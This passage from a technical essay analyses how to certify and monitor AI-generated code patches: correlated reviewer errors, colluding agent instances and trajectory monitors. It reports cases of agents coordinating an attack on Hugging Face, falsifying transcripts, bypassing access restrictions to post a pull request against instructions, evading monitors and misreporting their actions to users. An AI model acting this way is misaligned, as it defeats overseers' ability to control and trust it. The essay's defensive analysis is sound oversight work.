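| A reviewer reads each session separately | Can see both halves | Sees one half at a time |

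Limits on each account's spending have the same weakness, while a limit on the service's total spending holds however many accounts there are.

Such failures have already happened outside code review. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers had divided the harmful work among several instances of Claude.

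Rules about accounts can still stop a single careless or hostile instance, and they make the records easier to interpret. But a consumer shouldn't rely on them to limit the total harm.

### Two reviewers who each miss one bad patch in ten

Adding a second AI reviewer seems to multiply safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the general argument for several layers of protection with layers that each fail 10% of the time, and asks whether the layers share ways of failing. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad patches and their misses are independent, both miss only

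0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects both, perhaps because neither considers that a log can contain personal data. This cause defeats both reviewers on 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of bad patches. Each reviewer also misses another 7% independently, so the total is

0.1 × 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7)² = 0.03 + 0.0049 ≈ 3.5%

The second reviewer still lowers the rate at which bad patches get through from 10% to 3.5%, but that is three and a half times the rate the simple multiplication gives. A third reviewer with the same weakness lowers it only to about 3.03%, and no number of such reviewers can bring it below 3%.

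Reliability engineers call the 30% in this example the *beta factor*. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines it as the fraction of a component's failure rate due to events that disable the whole group. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a small common cause can dominate the joint failure rate when each barrier rarely fails on its own.

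*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The table uses the formula above, with a miss rate of 10% for each reviewer.

| Beta factor | Where the figure comes from | Two reviewers both miss | Lowest rate with any number of such reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Independence | 1.0% | Near 0 |
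| 5% | Top of the range an engineering standard expects for diverse electronics | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 30% | The example above | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 46% | Estimate from a panel of models from seven families | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 90% | Assumption for a reviewer from the producer's own family | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The last two figures are much less well supported than the second. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 46% from a test in which models judged text rather than audits, and they treat the resulting 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with that test. They chose the 90% without measuring it.

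### How closely models' errors match

Several studies have measured how often models that judge other systems' output go wrong together. A correlation of 0 between two judges' errors means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always err on the same items. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However large the panel, this never exceeds 1/ρ. The table compares *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026).

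| Study | Judges | Independent votes | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9, from seven model families | 2.0 to 2.5 | About 0.44, by Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 2.6 | 0.53 within a family, 0.34 across families |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 | 0.36 to 0.39 for one model trained with different random seeds, 0.24 on average across models |

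For two reviewers who each miss a share p of bad patches, a correlation of ρ means that both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10%, the within-family correlation of 0.53 gives a 5.8% chance that both reviewers fail, and the cross-family correlation of 0.34 gives 4.1%. The 30% beta factor in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so it looks reasonable or slightly optimistic for reviewers from different families, and too optimistic for two from the same family. These figures are only a rough guide, since none of the judges was reviewing patches.

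Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Such agreement was more common between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, even those from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

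If better training halved each reviewer's miss rate to 5% but doubled the beta factor to 60%, the rate at which both miss would fall only from 3.5% to 3.0%. Newer models have since replaced those used in these studies, so the trend may have changed, but a consumer shouldn't assume that it has.

The results for code are similar. Nogueira and colleagues combined programs by majority vote and got 43 to 44% of the improvement they would have got if the programs had failed independently. With programs from only one model, they got less than 30%. Ron and colleagues' results are more encouraging. The average program failed on 387 inputs, but the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 131. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group's programs make.

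### What a reviewer from another family adds

Fewer experiments directly test how models review patches than how they write them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by a new session of Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. If the two models' misses had been independent, the mixed pair should have found about 64%.

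The advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. On code alone, the same-model reviewer scored highest. Song's paper is a single-author preprint that used a program to match findings to errors, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the reviewer's ability can matter. On 116 programming problems, review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%, but review by GPT-5.5 lowered Claude's pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewers could rewrite the programs but not run them, and GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced a correct program with a wrong one. A consumer can prevent such replacements by letting reviewers reject patches but not edit them,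 though a weak reviewer may then reject good patches.

Different models can also fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that diversity doesn't remove a common failure when every participant uses the same faulty evidence. For example, a stored summary of the logger that leaves out customer records could mislead reviewers from five model families at once, so at least one reviewer should read the code itself.

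### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity skills test. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

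The incident shows that instances can coordinate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. Some risked their own tasks in experiments meant to gain information for the others, so this was not just many agents making the same mistake. The incident also shows that a design intended to isolate agents may fail.

It doesn't establish that agents will divide a violation among separately certified patches, since the agents in these tests were not submitting patches to a consumer who required certificates. It also doesn't show how often such coordination would occur in ordinary development. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to Anderson, OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for these tests and used models with fewer restrictions on cyber tasks.

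METR could identify the coordination because it had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The attack's effects alone would have been much weaker evidence. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a consumer needs records that producers can't alter.

Anderson's first lesson is that safety often fails to compose, because a group of agents may lack the safe properties of its members or have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. His second is that failures may be correlated across instances. When one instance starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others in that situation are likely to do the same. They may influence each other, or they may all react to something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository. In the second case, the result could look like collusion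 even though the instances need not have communicated.

Anderson therefore advises that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. The measured correlations support this advice, but they also suggest that using a different family removes only part of the shared weakness.

He also warns against treating all coordination as collusion. Companies train agents to work under a coordinating agent, and OpenAI believes this training was an important reason the agents deferred to one another. Training for authorised coordination may therefore make collusion more likely. It remains unclear how strongly bad behaviour spreads between agents, because those that discovered the others were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

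### Separate duties, diverse reviewers and isolation

*Separation of duties* means that no one party controls every step of a sensitive process. In code review, whoever writes a patch must not also approve it. Two instances of one model with different accounts formally satisfy this rule, but they may share blind spots and an unauthorised aim.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence by who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a separate internal team gets the bottom grade if it uses an agent from the same family as the one it audits. With their assumed beta factor of 90% and a 60% chance that the team reports what it finds, the audit reveals only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and the audit could in principle detect. This estimate may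 be too pessimistic. With the correlation of 0.53 from *SynthAVE*, a second reviewer would catch about 42% of what the first missed, before accounting for findings that go unreported.

Separation of duties is still worthwhile because it limits what each instance can do. A reviewer that can't edit the patch, change its own instructions or merge code has fewer ways to help a hostile producer. The consumer should also choose the reviewer, so that a producer can't pick a cooperative one. Random assignment protects less than it would with human staff, though, because instances of one model may all be willing to cooperate in a violation or all be unwilling.

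For faults that a precise rule can describe, a conventional program is a better second reviewer than another language model. It shares no training with the producer and can't collude with it. Ghanem and Al-Bander include such checks in their highest grade for technical independence, but warn that a checker can still inherit faults from the data it reads or from a mistaken specification. Language models from other families remain useful for problems that nobody has written a rule for.

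Isolation is most useful between producers and reviewers, and among reviewers until each has given a verdict. Song describes a pilot in which reviewers at later stages could see earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Isolation doesn't prevent shared errors, as the geometry mistake shows, and complete isolation between producers would bring back accidents like the stale price.

Producers could instead communicate through one channel that the consumer records and the producers can't edit. Any contact outside that channel would then be a reason to investigate, whatever the patches look like. Producers would still share the codebase, where each can read what the others have merged, so the consumer would also have to check the merged state.

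## Monitoring the AI as well as its code

Records of what each producer read and did can explain a violation after it happens. A *monitor* is a person or system that uses such records while the AI is still working. A certificate describes only the submitted code, but a monitor adds evidence about how the AI produced it and can sometimes stop the AI before there is a patch to check.

### What the process can reveal

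A monitor can draw on the producer's actions, its requests for access and its stated reasoning. With current models, much of the stated reasoning is in the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a task before answering. In the log-and-upload example, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | What it might show | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The producer of patch 2 read the logger's code first, so it probably knew what the log contained | Careful honest producers read nearby code too |
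| Requests for access | The producer asked for customer records that its task didn't need | Tasks often turn out to need more than anyone expected |
| Stated reasoning | A plan to get customer records to the vendor | A producer may not write down its real reasons |

Sometimes an AI's actions break a rule even though its code is fine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a pull request on GitHub, and spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access to submit one. Six later record-setting entries cited the idea it submitted. A certificate for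 that pull request could have been valid, because the violation was in submitting it at all.

Process evidence also covers changes that never pass through a merge. A whole-state certificate assumes that nobody alters the live system by hand, and a monitor that reads the AI's commands can detect when this assumption fails. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's staff can give internally deployed models access to code repositories, Slack and internal infrastructure, and its monitoring of these models focuses on bypassed restrictions and sensitive data sent to unauthorised destinations.

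A monitor that looks for bad intentions is much less useful against accidental violations, because the reasoning behind two honestly written patches would be only about faults and vendor support.

### Monitors with and without a record

Suppose two companies receive identical upload patches, written in identical sessions. At the first company, the log contains only timings. At the second, it contains customer records because the logging patch was merged three weeks earlier. A monitor that judges only the current step gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. If it allows the upload, it misses the leak at the second company, and if it flags the upload, it raises a false alarm at the first. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the difference between the logs isn't in the monitor's input.

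How much a monitor can connect depends on how far its record extends.

| What the monitor's record covers | Both patches in one session | One producer, two sessions | Two producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current step | Can't connect them | Can't connect them | Can't connect them |
| The current session | Can connect them | Can't connect them | Can't connect them |
| All of one producer's sessions | Can connect them | Can connect them | Can't connect them |
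| All work on the codebase | Can connect them | Can connect them | Can connect them |

OpenAI moved beyond the first row after its long-running model caused problems that earlier tests had not revealed. It concluded that judging single actions was no longer enough, because each step may look acceptable while the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. Its new monitor reads the whole *trajectory*, everything the model has done so far in a run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

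To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running, so the lack of harm seems to owe as much to luck as to low severity. The model also might not have attempted the same actions in the replays, so they measure the improvement only roughly.

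A record of one trajectory does not connect patches from different producers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a later system with several layers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that an AI reviewer checks internal work by the coding agent Codex, reading the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads further back and reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another stage compares the transcripts with network logs and earlier incidents.

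This saves a lot of computing, but it has the same weakness as Datadog's two-stage screening of pull requests. If the first reviewer finds nothing wrong with the upload session, the investigator that might have connected it to the logging session never starts.

Random checks reduce this problem only slightly. For work that first goes through automatic classifiers, OpenAI sends on a random 5% of what the classifiers clear. If a company did the same with coding sessions, the chance of selecting both the logging session and the upload session would be

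0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

The sample is more useful for estimating how many violations the classifiers miss. If it contains three, the classifiers probably cleared about 60 in total.

A monitor's record should therefore include ordinary facts as well as suspicions. The logging patch raises no suspicion when it arrives, so a list of past alerts would not include it. The privilege ledger could supply the missing fact if the consumer keeps the entry for as long as the code is in use. Deleting session records after 90 days is common for privacy reasons, but it would remove the record of one patch before a second arrived six months later. Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) found that monitors often miss harmful changes spread over several pull requests, and that keeping track across pull requests helps.

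### A proof and a detection rate

If the checker is sound, a valid certificate is true whichever model wrote the code. A monitor offers only a detection rate d, the probability that it raises an alert when there is a violation. If a producer makes k attempts and the monitor's misses are independent, the probability that at least one attempt escapes is

1 − d^k

With d = 95%, this is 64% after 20 attempts.

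That calculation assumes the producer can keep trying. A consumer who stops the producer at the first alert does much better, because an average of (1 − d)/d violations go undetected before then.

| Detection rate | Average violations before the first alert |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 70% | 0.43 |
| 35% | 1.86 |

An alert about the process can justify suspending a producer and re-examining its earlier patches, but a failed certificate normally does not, since honest producers often fail to find a proof. The figures are less reassuring for the customer records, since a single undetected leak may be enough to cause the harm. They also depend on the consumer stopping every instance that might continue the work.

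A new model can change d even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write down incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from such tests, and that overall Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

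Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which it considered good news for monitoring. That changed quickly. Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1% on one measure of this control and Astra scored 60.9%, so a monitor's detection rate on Sol would be a poor basis for trusting it with Astra.

Falling monitorability also makes the number of alerts harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags is the number of violations multiplied by the detection rate, so these invented figures show two ways for it to halve:

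| | Old model | New model behaves better | New model is harder to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Flags | 16 | 8 | 8 |

OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, and the simulation's flags may not have depended much on the chain of thought. But a consumer who has only the number of flags can't tell which explanation is right. The consumer could estimate the detection rate separately by planting known violations in test sessions, but would have to repeat this for each new model.

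Planted violations tend to resemble known ones, and so do replays of past incidents. NDTV Profit reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the actual breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that nobody has published an independent validation of this result. In response to OpenAI's July statement, the blogger thezvi argued that anyone who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". That seems too harsh for testing against past incidents, which any sensible team would do, but it is a fair objection to treating the results as a forecast.

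A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A delay of up to 18 minutes would be too long if customer records were already being sent to the vendor, but for a patch, the consumer can delay the merge until the monitor has finished.

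### Training against the monitor

Penalising a model when its reasoning reveals misconduct may teach it to stop revealing the misconduct. OpenAI has observed agents that continued to exploit flaws in their rewards without mentioning this in their reasoning, so it leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor raises an alert during training. Under its September guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work also shouldn't see its reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

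Certificates have less of this problem. A producer trained to pass a sound checker can succeed only by supplying valid proofs, so more training produces more valid proofs. The producer may still learn to exploit a weak policy, but people can read the policy and correct it. A model's chain of thought doesn't have a fixed meaning as a proof does. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called it a "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo.

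A model's design can affect how much of its reasoning a monitor can read. Astra does some of its reasoning by passing data repeatedly through the same parts of the network instead of writing out each step. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. By December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing that developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they wanted the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

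A model's actions are harder to conceal than its reasons, because the system that runs it can record every file the model opens and every command it issues. As with provenance, the model's own account can't replace these records. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

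### Monitoring as one layer among several

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company uses alignment to make harmful actions less likely, security measures to limit what a model can reach, and monitoring to detect problems so that people can respond. In November, OpenAI added that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

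OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would turn this combination into a formal requirement. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive argument from evidence about risk, as in aviation or nuclear power. Unlike a proof, such an argument can't be checked by a small program, so people have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only training, not how a company should accept patches from a finished model.

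A consumer of patches has good reasons to add a monitor. It can detect a harmful plan that no policy covers, and it can help establish whether a violation was an accident. OpenAI estimates that its system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, which seems acceptable for important code. The case against relying on a monitor is also strong. Its detection rate is uncertain and may be falling, it may share blind spots with the producer, and false alarms take up engineers' time. A monitor also has to be switched on to be of any use, and OpenAI's monitors were off when the Hugging Face incident began.

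The consumer can get most of the benefit without weakening the certificates by requiring both:

merge only if the certificate is valid and no alert is unresolved

The second condition can only block patches, so every merged state still satisfies the policy. This would no longer be guaranteed if the company waived the certificate whenever the monitor raised no alert. A team under pressure may find that exception tempting, especially after months without an alert.

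Suppose there are 100 harmful combinations of patches and the policy covers 60 of them. Whole-state certificates stop those 60. If a monitor detects 70% of harmful combinations, whether or not the policy covers them, it stops 28 of the other 40, and 12 get through. With the monitor alone, 30 get through. If the detection rate halves to 35% with the next model, 26 get through with certificates and 65 without them.
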